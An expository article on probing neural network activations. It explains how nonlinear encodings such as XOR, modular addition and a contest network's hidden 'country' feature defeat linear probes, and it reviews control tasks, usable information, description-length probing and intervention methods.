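Before the ReLU, both classes have the mean (1, 0), and a trained probe stays at 50% accuracy. The ReLU changes only the −1 in the first row of the table, which becomes 0. This moves the mean of class 0 to (1, ½) and makes the classes linearly separable. A final head that computes h₁ − 2h₂ − ½ classifies every point correctly, and a linear probe can do the same.

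The ring needs four units: ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). Their sum is |x₁| + |x₂|, which is at most √2 ≈ 1.41 in the disc and at least 2 in the ring. A threshold of 1.7 separates the two without computing any squares.

Probe accuracy can therefore jump from chance to perfect across a single ReLU, even the last one in the network. The feature that a linear probe misses in *One axis and two features* may be encoded this way. Other networks use different nonlinear encodings. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small recurrent networks that distinguish items by magnitude rather than direction.

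### Modular addition

XOR is also addition modulo 2, where 1 + 1 wraps round to 0. Addition modulo a larger number P works like the hours on a clock. With P = 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7. A network can learn this as a classification task, with the pair (a, b) as input and the P possible sums as classes.

For every answer c and every a, exactly one b satisfies a + b = c modulo P. Within each class, a therefore takes every value equally often, and so does b. If a layer's activations have the form f(a) + g(b), their mean is the same in all P classes, whatever f and g are. Because the class means are equal, a linear probe trained on all pairs stays at chance loss, even if the activations determine both numbers exactly.

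A good linear classifier may exist even when logistic regression fails to find it. If an activation equals the ordinary sum a + b, a linear classifier can correctly classify all P middle values of that sum, which cover about 75% of all pairs. Logistic regression on the same activation stays at chance.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer solves the task for P = 113. It had one layer, consisting of four attention heads followed by a ReLU network with 512 hidden units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its accuracy on the rest eventually came close to 100%. They found that it used the following algorithm:

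1. The input embedding represents each number by its position on several circles, as cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where each frequency w is a multiple of 2π/113.
2. The attention heads and the ReLU units multiply these values to form cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar expression for the sine.
3. The output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) for each answer c, which is a linear function of the values from step 2. This is largest when c is the correct answer.

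Before step 2, the activations depend on a and b only separately, so every class has the same mean. The mean of the products varies from class to class, because cos(wa)cos(wb) averages to ½cos(wc) over all pairs with a + b = c.

The network used five frequencies. One frequency isn't enough in practice, because at 14 · 2π/113 an answer off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, while the correct answer gets 1. Adding the cosines for all five frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer and the others.

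Several tests support this account. Sines and cosines of w(a + b) explain 93–98% of the variance along the ten directions that the output layer uses. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions of the ReLU activations, the loss halved. Removing only these ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Four more training runs from other random seeds learned the same algorithm, using three or four frequencies.

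They did not report linear-probe scores, but their analysis suggests that a probe placed between attention and the ReLU units would do somewhat better than chance, because two of the four heads already form products. In these two heads, the attention weight on *a* depends on both numbers and multiplies what the head copies.

The stages are more clearly separated in a more recent network, a two-layer transformer that Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) describe in *Assign and Add*. They trained it to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59, where either number could be a variable defined earlier in the sequence. The vector that enters its only ReLU network is very nearly the sum of one vector for a and one for b, and linear probes can't read the answer from such a sum. They report that linear probes fail before the ReLU network and succeed after it, but give no accuracies. They also extracted the part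 of the model that turns this sum into an answer, and it was right on 99.94% of all pairs.

In this model, the input to each ReLU unit is close to cos(α) + cos(β), where α depends only on a and β only on b. Without explicit multiplication, ReLU(cos α + cos β) produces the term (8/3π²)·cos(α + β) ≈ 0.27·cos(α + β), along with other terms that aren't needed. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows that this term is enough for accurate classification by giving explicit weights for a network with one hidden layer of such units, whose phases are random. The output weights use the sum of each unit's two phases, so the useful terms add up while the others average out. The probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of units grows.

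The equal-means argument applies to any network that adds separate vectors for the two numbers before its first nonlinear function, such as the two-layer networks in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). It does not depend on the other details that vary between trained networks. According to *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), the input weights of fully connected ReLU networks look more like square waves than cosines, though their phases follow the same rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that different training settings lead to different circuits, and that fully connected networks use many more frequencies than transformers.

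The closest measured score comes from Saurez and colleagues, whose linear probe reached roughly 20% on modular division. The probe may have beaten chance because attention had already mixed the two numbers, as in Nanda and colleagues' network.

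## A 64-unit layer that hides one feature from linear probes

A small text classifier from 2026 has a layer with this kind of entanglement, and many people have analyzed it. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained the network to predict eight yes/no features of short texts and made it the subject of a contest, *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. After a particular layer, all but one of the features had their own direction. Contestants had to identify the remaining feature and explain how the layer represents it.

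The exception is the "country" feature, which indicates whether the text mentions a country. BlueDot lists more than a hundred correct submissions. The detailed measurements come from a few contestants who posted their analyses on an online forum.

### The readings across layers

A frozen, pretrained sentence encoder turns each text into 384 numbers, which then pass through five fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. The eight outputs are separate probabilities, so "Should I eat pizza?" can count both as a question and as a mention of food. The other features include number, color, sentiment, person and body part. The puzzle concerns the third of the four hidden layers, which has 64 units.

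| What predicts "country" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer earlier | 0.99 |
| Linear probe, puzzle layer | 0.43–0.445 |
| Nonlinear probe, puzzle layer | 0.96–0.97 |
| Linear probe, one layer later | 0.96 |
| Whole network | 0.964 |

In one solver's sample of 1,500 texts, 746 mentioned a country, so chance accuracy for that feature is about 50%. Linear probes on the puzzle layer detect the other seven features with about 97% accuracy or higher. One layer later, probes can detect the country feature again, as expected, because that layer is the input to the head.

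### Why a score can fall below 50%

An accuracy of 0.43 is not good evidence of a hidden signal. Reversing every answer would raise it to 0.57, but an analyst would need the test labels to know to reverse them. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* (2022) reports the same problem in disease forecasts and interprets below-chance scores as an absence of predictive skill. Accuracy was well above 50% on the training data, so an analyst could not have known from those data that the forecasts would do worse than guessing on new cases.

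None of the solvers tested why the probe scored below 50%, so any explanation is an inference. Sampling error alone seems unlikely to explain it. With 1,500 test texts, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and the probe's 44.5% would be more than four standard errors below 50%.

A better candidate is anti-learning, in which models reliably do worse than guessing on examples left out of training. Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020) describe data that produce this effect in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*. XOR is the simplest case. If we leave out the point (1, 1), a line can separate the other three, but it puts (1, 1) on the wrong side. They also tested all 256 patterns of eight bits, with parity as the class, leaving out one pattern at a time. A naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each bit separately, got every left-out pattern wrong.

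Something similar could happen in the puzzle layer if "country" texts and the rest have almost the same mean activations. Suppose the two means match exactly over the whole dataset, and we split it into n training texts and m test texts, with balanced classes in both parts. If Δ is the mean of the "country" texts minus the mean of the others, then

n·Δ_train + m·Δ_test = 0

Any accidental difference in the training set therefore comes with an opposite difference in the test set. A probe that relies on the training difference will, on average, give higher "country" scores to the test texts that don't mention a country. With four times as many training texts as test texts, the test difference is four times as large as the training difference. Nobody has reported whether the means in the puzzle layer match this closely.

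### Finding the shape of the boundary

A small neural network used as a nonlinear probe can show that the information is present, but not what form it takes. One solver therefore started with simple explanations, such as "country" being a logical combination of two other labels (for example, food XOR person). The solver compared "country" with the XOR, AND and OR of all 21 pairs of the other features. The best of these 63 combinations matched it on 51.2% of the texts, which ruled the idea out.

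Assigning each text to the class with the nearer mean gave 49.5% accuracy. The solver concluded that the "country" texts have no single centre, but the result doesn't support this, because the test also fails when both classes are spread around the same centre.

The length of the activation vector was more informative. As a score for "country", it had an AUC of 0.21, so texts that mention a country tend to have shorter vectors. Reversing the score gives an AUC of 0.79. The reversal is legitimate here because length was not fitted to the labels, and an AUC this far from 0.5 is a real signal.

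The solver then fitted a quadratic probe, a logistic regression with squares and products among its inputs. Its score has the form

s(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + b

where x holds the activations' coordinates along the eight directions in which they vary most. The AUC rose from 0.487 for a linear probe to 0.973. With only two directions it was 0.86, and with about twelve it levelled off at 0.99.

The eigenvalues of A describe the shape of the boundary. Each gives the curvature of the score along one axis, and a negative eigenvalue means the score falls as a text moves away from the centre in either direction. The largest in magnitude was −8.47, followed by −2.58, and the other six were smaller than 1. The first axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944 and pointed in nearly the same direction as the linear probe for food, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The squared position along the food direction predicted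 "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

The four combinations of the country and food labels occurred 368, 386, 381 and 365 times. The labels are practically independent, so a correlation between them doesn't explain this.

Another solver reached a two-dimensional picture by a different route. A nonlinear probe with a penalty for every unit it used needed only 7 of the 64 units to reach 96.3%. Plotting the directions of greatest variation gave a shapeless blob, because the other seven features also contribute to the spread. So the solver trained a probe that first had to project all 64 activations onto a few dimensions and then predict "country" from those alone:

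| Input to the nonlinear probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One dimension | 0.947 |
| Two dimensions | 0.973 |
| All 64 units | 0.967 |

The projection had stretched and skewed the plane, so the solver corrected its axes before measuring distances. In the corrected plane, "country" texts form four small clusters near the centre, and the other texts lie farther out. Distance from the centre alone classifies 94.8% of the texts correctly for "country". The angle around the centre predicts food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but "country" with only 46.3%.

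### A slab, a bullseye and an XOR

The solvers described the encoding in three ways. In one account, "country" texts fill a slab, a flat layer of space around the middle of the food axis. In another, they form a bullseye in a plane. A third solver called the encoding a pure XOR with food. These accounts are largely compatible, as an idealised version with four positions on the food axis shows:

| Position | Mentions food | Mentions a country |
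|---|---|---|
| −3 | No | No |
| −1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |

The sign of the position encodes "food", and its distance from zero encodes "country". Both "country" classes have a mean position of 0, so logistic regression for "country" stays at chance.

In the XOR description, a lower position means "country" among food texts and a higher position means "country" among the rest. The solver who proposed this description projected the activations onto the axis that separates "country" within each food group, then multiplied the result by +1 or −1 depending on food. This raised a linear probe's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.93. In the idealised version, the multiplication turns the positions into their distances from zero (3, 1, 1 and 3), so the slab and the XOR describe the same code.

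The XOR account is also consistent with the failed search for logical combinations. That search compared "country" with combinations of the network's other labels. In the XOR account, food combines with a text's position inside its food group, which isn't one of the eight labels.

The bullseye includes a second axis that the slab leaves out. This axis matters only a little. Going from one dimension to two raised accuracy from 0.947 to 0.973, and the second eigenvalue was less than a third of the first. A boundary that curves strongly along one axis and weakly along another is a stretched ellipse, and ignoring the weaker curvature leaves a slab. The bullseye is the more complete description because it also accounts for the four clusters, which correspond to the combinations of food and sentiment.

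The one-dimensional result also shows that the linear probe's score understates what a linear classifier could do. On a single axis, "country" texts occupy the middle, with the other texts on both sides. At least one side holds no more than half of the other texts, or about a quarter of the total. Removing the boundary on that side leaves a single threshold and lowers accuracy from 0.947 to no less than about 0.70. A linear classifier with roughly 70% accuracy must therefore exist, although ordinary probe training doesn't find it. Its accuracy is still far below the network's 96%, so the layer does entangle "country" nonlinearly.

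### Moving texts across the boundary

A probe might find a pattern that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses the bullseye, the solver who found it changed a text's position in the plane, kept the layer's other 62 dimensions fixed, and ran the tail on the edited activations. The network's output was "country" inside an elliptical region around the centre and "no country" outside it.

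Moving texts without a country inward, along their original direction from the centre, flipped the network's country prediction in 82.1% of cases. Moving "country" texts outward flipped it in 99.2%. The other seven predictions changed in 0.6–1.2% of cases. Inward moves may have worked less often because the region is an ellipse, so a text has to get closer to the centre along the short axis than along the long one.

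The solver also looked for the plane without a probe or labels. For each text, the gradient of the network's "country" score gives the direction in the 64 dimensions that would change the score fastest. Two dimensions contained 97.3% of the variation in these gradients, so the network's sensitivity to "country" is almost entirely two-dimensional. The gradients' plane had an overlap of 0.757 with the best probe's plane, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18. Even the best probe's plane is therefore slightly tilted from the one the network uses. For less accurate probes, the overlap was only about 0.33.

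Finally, the solver replaced each text's position in the probe's plane with the average position. The network's accuracy on "country" fell to 0.501, while the other features lost at most about two points. An average position near the centre would make the network answer "country" for every text, which is right about half the time. The test shows that the tail doesn't use any copy of "country" outside the plane. It doesn't show that no usable copy exists there, as the solver concluded. Checking for one would require training a new nonlinear probe on the other 62 dimensions.

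The solver who proposed the XOR ran a separate test with Distributed Alignment Search, a method that learns which direction to exchange between two inputs to change the output in a predicted way. Exchanging a single coordinate flipped the network's answers, which agrees with the finding that one axis carries most of the code.

### How the ReLU removed the linear copy

The previous layer encodes "country" both linearly and as distance from a centre. The weighted sums that enter the puzzle layer's ReLU preserve both encodings. The linear one is almost entirely in 53 of the 64 units, whose sums are negative for nearly every text. A linear probe on those 53 sums reaches 98.1%, while one on the other 11 reaches 47.6%.

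The ReLU sets nearly all of those 53 values to zero, which erases the differences between the classes. The remaining output comes mostly from the other 11 units, which contain the bullseye. The bullseye already existed before the ReLU, since distance from the centre classifies 93.1% of texts correctly before it and 94.8% after it. The ReLU only deletes the linear copy. In Belcher's networks, by contrast, ReLUs nearly always raised linear-probe accuracy.

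The architecture did not require this loss. Reversing the signs of the weights and constants that feed those 53 units would make their values mostly positive, and the ReLU would let them through. The layer hardly used these units, which casts doubt on one solver's suggestion that "country" shares an axis with food because the network ran out of free directions.

The next layer converts distance from the centre back into a form a linear head can use. Each of its 16 most important units for "country" outputs zero on one side of a line across the plane, and its output grows steadily on the other side. These active sides face outward in different directions, so a text far from the centre in any direction activates some of the units.

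This works like the four units that separated the ring from the disc, but with more directions the sum follows the distance more closely. If N units point in evenly spaced directions u₁ to u_N and all their lines pass through the centre, the sum for a text at position x, at distance r from the centre, is

ReLU(u₁·x) + … + ReLU(u_N·x) ≈ N·r/π

because the average of max(0, cos θ) around a circle is 1/π. With 16 units, the sum varies by only about 2% as the text moves around the centre at a fixed distance. The final head can then apply a single threshold. In the real network the directions are unevenly spaced, which makes the boundary an ellipse instead of a circle.

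### A network made for a contest

All these measurements come from one network. Because the solvers agree, they probably described it correctly, but their agreement gives little evidence of how often such layers arise in ordinary training. Their analyses are forum posts, though several come with public code.

BlueDot doesn't explain in its contest description how it produced the encoding. The solver who traced the ReLU's effect suspected adversarial training, in which a network is trained both to perform its task and to make a linear probe fail at a chosen layer. A 98% accurate linear copy of the feature disappears abruptly at exactly one layer, which fits that suspicion.

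Two networks trained by another contestant offer a rough comparison. They had nearly the same architecture and were trained on the eight labels, with three of the 64 units constrained but no penalty for linear readability. Linear probes on the corresponding layer detected "country" with an AUC above 0.999 in both. Ordinary training therefore doesn't seem to hide this feature, although results from two modified networks don't rule out that it sometimes would.

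## What a successful nonlinear probe shows

A nonlinear probe that scores well where linear probes fail shows that the layer contains information about the class. In an accurate network without bypasses, we already know this because the layers after it act as a nonlinear decoder of its activations. The probe's success can rule out some mistakes, such as activations paired with the wrong labels, but we learn little from it about how the layer represents the class or how much of the computation the earlier layers have done. For that, we need to know how simple a decoder can be and still succeed, and whether the network uses the pattern that the decoder finds.

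A nonlinear probe's success is more informative when it isn't guaranteed, for example when the probe receives only a pooled vector or when the network never learned to predict the label.

### Reading the answer or computing it

A strong probe may compute the answer itself. If a layer merely copies two input bits, a probe with two hidden ReLU units can compute their XOR perfectly, even though the network has not computed any part of it. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe an extreme case. Some captioning systems freeze an image encoder and train a language model to write captions from its output. The language model is technically a probe on the encoder, but nobody would conclude that the encoder can write captions.

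Some researchers argue for nonlinear probes on the grounds that a probe should resemble the network it examines, because it then measures the information that such a network could use.

A layer that encodes the class nonlinearly is not sharply distinct from one that holds only the information needed to compute it. The two copied bits fit both descriptions. Layers differ in how much computation remains, and most of the methods below try to measure that.

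### Control tasks

A large probe can also memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

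They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are some of their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags could therefore come from memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units removed much of the memorising with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the usual remedy, didn't reliably help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive rather than as proof that the layer lacks the property, since the probe may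 or may not have relied on a shortcut.

A control task must attach its random labels to something that recurs in both the training and the test data, as words do. If every image gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new images, and the control accuracy can't be used to measure memorisation. The control should also test for the shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning recovers the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they had detected more than position.

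Selectivity has two weaknesses. First, control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe, because a layer that makes word identity easy to read also makes random tags easy to learn. Hewitt and Liang suspected this when ELMo's first layer had slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Second, selectivity can disagree with other tests of a probe. The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

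The other weakness, which matters more for nonlinear entanglement, is that the control task measures memorising, and a probe can compute an answer without memorising anything. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best solver of the control task is a pure memoriser. A probe that learned to compute the parity of ten raw bits, and got it right on patterns it had never seen, would have high selectivity even though the layer had only copied the bits.

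### Charging the probe for its complexity

Usable information makes the choice of probe part of the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

Here H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach using the activations h, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without them. The loss on each example is −log₂ of the probability given to the true class.

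For XOR, guessing and the best linear probe both have a loss of 1 bit per example, so the linearly usable information is zero. Adding the product x₁x₂ to the probe brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the usable information 1 bit. After the two-unit ReLU layer described earlier, the usable information is 1 bit for linear probes too. Usable information can therefore rise from layer to layer, unlike mutual information. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information and again doesn't measure how hard the class is to read. The definition doesn't specify which family V to use.

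The probe family doesn't have to be fixed so strictly if we score probes by description length, which takes into account what a probe has to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, sender and receiver both train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂p bits to send.

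Encoding 1,000 labels from two balanced classes takes 1,000 bits without a probe. Suppose one probe guesses for the first 50 labels and is then right 98% of the time, with matching confidence. Each later label takes about 0.141 bits on average, so the total is 50 + 950 × 0.141 ≈ 184 bits. Another probe reaches the same accuracy only after 500 labels, so it needs 500 + 500 × 0.141 ≈ 571 bits. The second probe had to learn much more from the labels to reach that accuracy. Logistic regression on XOR would never get below about 1,000 bits.

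The paper tested this on a probe with two hidden layers, which Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity (4.2 points). It argues that description length doesn't require tuning the probe's size first, but description length still depends on the training method. A short code shows that the class is easy to learn from the layer, but a long one may only mean that this kind of probe learns it slowly.

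### A ladder of probes

A simpler approach is to train several probes of increasing power on the same activations, with the same training and test split, and find the weakest one that works. A natural sequence is a linear probe, then a probe that also uses squares and products of the activations, then a small neural network.

The quadratic step is enough for XOR, the ring and the puzzle layer, but ten-bit parity needs a network. A quadratic probe's success is more informative than a network's because the quadratic weights give the shape of the boundary, as in the puzzle layer. However, the quadratic step can take a lot of computation, because a layer of 64 activations has 2,080 squares and products, while one of 4,096 has about 8.4 million. Projecting the activations onto a few directions first makes the step practical but may discard the directions that matter.

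A linear probe on the next layer is also a nonlinear probe on the current one, because it uses the network's own trained layer as its hidden layer. If it succeeds, one more layer of the network's computation makes the class linearly readable. The probe has no separate hidden layer that could have learned the task from the probe's training labels.

### The 2026 measurements

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested three increasingly powerful readouts on six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 12 tasks such as naming a country's capital. The simplest was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the activations of an earlier layer. The second was a simple "tuned lens", which first rescales and shifts each activation separately. The third was a network with 1,024 hidden units and its own control task. A task counted as readable if the right token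 was among a readout's ten best guesses at least 10% of the time. The network also had to beat its control by 5 points.

The logit lens worked on 61 of the 72 pairs of model and task. The tuned lens worked on one more and the small network on another five. Nothing worked on the last five. In the clearest case, Google's Gemma-2-9B had to give the first letter of a word. Both lenses reached a top-10 accuracy of only 0.081 at their best layers, while the small network reached 0.912 and its control 0.346. Ten guesses among 26 equally common letters would include the right one 38% of the time, so the control did about as well as a probe that ignored its input.

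Nadaf concludes that the letter was encoded nonlinearly, but did not test a freshly trained linear classifier. The logit lens has no trained weights of its own. The tuned lens was trained to imitate the last layer's activations, not to identify letters, and it can't combine one activation with another. An ordinary linear probe could have used any direction in the layer and might have done far better than 0.081.

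This also may not be a case of an accurate network with unreadable layers. The logit lens at the last layer is essentially the model's own output, so a low score there suggests that the model rarely ranked the expected token among its top ten on these prompts.

Without the control, Nadaf would have counted six false successes on the task of naming an object's colour. The small network scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in all six models, but its control scored between 0.88 and 0.99, because there are only about eight colours and ten guesses cover nearly all of them. A test this easy to pass without using the input also can't show that the information is absent, and three of the five unreadable pairs come from this task.

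The "probe gap" in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* has a similar weakness. It is the difference in accuracy between the logit lens and a small trained network. The gap was largest for geography questions put to Gemma-2-2B, where the logit lens scored 28% and the network scored 100%. The model itself answered only 60% of these questions correctly, so the network must have supplied some answers that the model's later layers didn't produce. The network's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what the model had stored.

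A linear correction may also account for much of this gap. The same study trained a fuller tuned lens, which learns a linear correction for each layer, and this raised the geography score at layer 22 from 26% to 70%. In other tasks, the correction moved the first readable layer two to five layers earlier but did not close the gap.

The study trained an ordinary logistic regression only to separate two groups of prompts, and it scored above 93% at every layer. The groups in the study's steering experiments were very unequal. In one task, 4 prompts had the target answer and 502 did not. If the probe used those groups, always choosing the larger one would score between 88% and 99%, depending on the task. The result therefore doesn't show whether the answers were linearly readable.

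Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, compared nonlinear and linear probes more directly. They trained image classifiers on data with partly random labels, which the networks memorised at the expense of their test accuracy. An earlier probe of theirs could often classify test images from a hidden layer better than the network did. For each class, it finds a set of perpendicular directions p₁ to p_k that capture 99% of the variance in that class's activations. It then assigns a new vector x to the class whose directions lie closest to it in angle. They proved that this amounts to choosing the class with the largest

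(x·p₁)² + … + (x·p_k)²

so the probe is quadratic. To see whether it needed to be, they built a linear counterpart with a single direction per class. The linear probe matched or beat the quadratic one in many layers, so a good deal of what the quadratic probe had found was linearly readable all along.

The main exception was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where the quadratic probe did substantially better in two early layers with 16,384 activations each. Ketha and Ramaswamy note that some other linear probe might match it. Their results make this plausible, because logistic regression usually did worse than their linear probe when many labels were random. They suspect that logistic regression fits the wrong labels too closely.

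The quadratic probe also scored well above chance on untrained networks with random weights. In those two ResNet layers, when many labels were random, it even beat the best test accuracy that the full network reached during training. Its success on untrained networks can't be due to anything they had learned, so running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network is a useful check that takes little compute.

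### Interventions and the dilemma of nonlinear maps

A probe's score can't show that the network uses the information the probe found. Editing the puzzle network's activations showed that it does use this information, and similar edits showed that Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in a board game, uses its internal record of the board.

Distributed Alignment Search, which one puzzle solver used, is a general test based on such edits. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as the order in which the names appear in "Ann and Bob went out. Bob gave the keys to". A reversible map then converts the layer's activations into new coordinates. The method swaps one or more coordinates between two inputs, maps the result back, and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The original version allows only rotations and reflections, so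 it can find only variables that the layer encodes linearly.

Some layers encode variables nonlinearly, so it seems natural to allow nonlinear maps as well, but the test becomes uninformative if the maps are unrestricted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations and that every layer can produce every output. The map can then work like a lookup table, sending each swapped combination to some activation that gives the desired answer.

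If a probe can apply any nonlinear map, a layer that has finished a computation is equivalent to one that hasn't. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe two ways to compute whether two pairs of bits both match or both differ. One procedure stores the results of both comparisons, b₁ and b₂, and combines them at the end. The other stores b₁ and the final answer, d. Each stored pair can be computed from the other, because d is 1 exactly when b₁ and b₂ are equal, and b₂ is 1 exactly when b₁ and d are equal. Yet a linear probe reads the answer perfectly from (b₁, d) and stays at chance on (b₁, b₂).

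Sutter and colleagues also showed in practice that nonlinear maps can succeed on models that can't do the task. With these maps, they reached 100% on the name task in language models with random weights. They also fitted the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that couldn't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map worked almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

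One reply is that the theorem only proves that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, or that the map works on new inputs. In one of their tests, even the nonlinear maps stayed near 50%, probably because they weren't flexible enough. Geiger and colleagues connect the issue to an old problem in philosophy. If any mapping counts, almost any physical system implements almost any computation, so we need to limit which mappings we accept. They look for that limit in generalisation and prediction. But testing on held-out examples isn't enough, since the maps for random networks also passed those tests.

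The training results suggest that the complexity of the simplest successful map is informative, because simpler maps began to work as the networks learned. This is also the reason for using a ladder of increasingly complex probes. In both cases, nobody has a principled rule for how much accuracy should justify a more complex map.

Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove every illusion. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man (−1) or a woman (+1), but has no outgoing connections. A separate direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The direction halfway between the two is u = (1, 1)/√2. Replacing a "man" sentence's coordinate along u with that of a "woman" sentence adds √2·u = (1, 1), which moves the activation by 1 along the verb direction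 even though both subjects are singular. If that shift changes "is" to "are", gender appears to control the verb.

They found such false features in real language models when they used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to test grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In the toy case, the illusion is easy to expose because changing only the gender neuron doesn't change the verb.

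## What the final linear head contributes

Besides nonlinear encoding, a possible explanation for weak probe scores in an accurate network is that most of the accuracy comes from the final head. The last hidden layer may hold many cues that are each barely better than guessing, which the head adds up into an accurate answer. Or the hidden layers may have learned little, and training fitted the head to almost random features.

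### Adding up weak cues

Suppose the last hidden layer has 16 channels on an 8×8 grid, and the head receives all 1,024 activations as a flattened vector. Within each of two balanced classes, the activations are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Their mean is +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other. The best way to guess the class from a single activation is by its sign, which is right 52% of the time.

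When we add activations together, the cues accumulate faster than the noise. The sum of k activations has a mean of ±0.05k but a standard deviation of only √k, so its mean lies 0.05√k standard deviations from zero. The sign of the sum is then right with probability

Φ(0.05√k)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For all 1,024 activations, this is Φ(1.6) = 94.5%. The last column of the table shows the best linear accuracy if the noise in every pair of activations has a correlation of 0.01.

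| Input to the probe | Activations | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| All channels at one position | 16 | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| One channel at all positions | 64 | 65.5% | 62.3% |
| A quarter of the layer | 256 | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| The whole layer | 1,024 | 94.5% | 68.3% |

A linear probe on this whole layer can match the head's 94.5% accuracy, but probes on small parts of the layer score low. A probe on a single unit scores 52%, which is hard to tell from guessing, and removing a unit lowers the head's accuracy by less than 0.01 points.

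A nonlinear probe wouldn't do any better. With independent noise, the log-odds between the two classes are 0.1·(x₁ + … + x_k), which is linear, so no classifier can beat the sign of the sum. Giving the probe more units raises its score when the cues are weak, whereas nonlinear entanglement such as XOR requires a nonlinear probe even when the probe receives the whole layer.

Some published probes received only a small part of a layer. In Alain and Bengio's Inception v3 experiment, probes received random samples of 1,000 activations, and 13 of the 17 probes sampled from more than 100,000. Suppose one of those layers, with 426,320 activations, held independent weak cues that together allowed 94.5% accuracy on a two-class task. A sample of 1,000 would then allow only 53%. Real activations are correlated, so sampling usually lowers accuracy less than this. In the correlated column, a sixteenth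 of the layer allows 62% accuracy, compared with a possible 68%.

But correlation also limits how much the head can gain. With a correlation of 0.01, even an infinitely large layer would reach only Φ(0.5) = 69%, because adding units doesn't cancel the noise they share. Nearby positions in a feature map respond to overlapping parts of the image, so 1,024 activations may provide far fewer than 1,024 independent cues.

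The probe also needs enough training data to find weak cues. Suppose it weights each activation by the difference between that activation's class means, estimated from n training examples. In the independent case, the probe's accuracy on new examples is about Φ(1.6/√(1 + 400/n)), or 76% for 100 training examples, 91% for 1,000 and 94% for 10,000.

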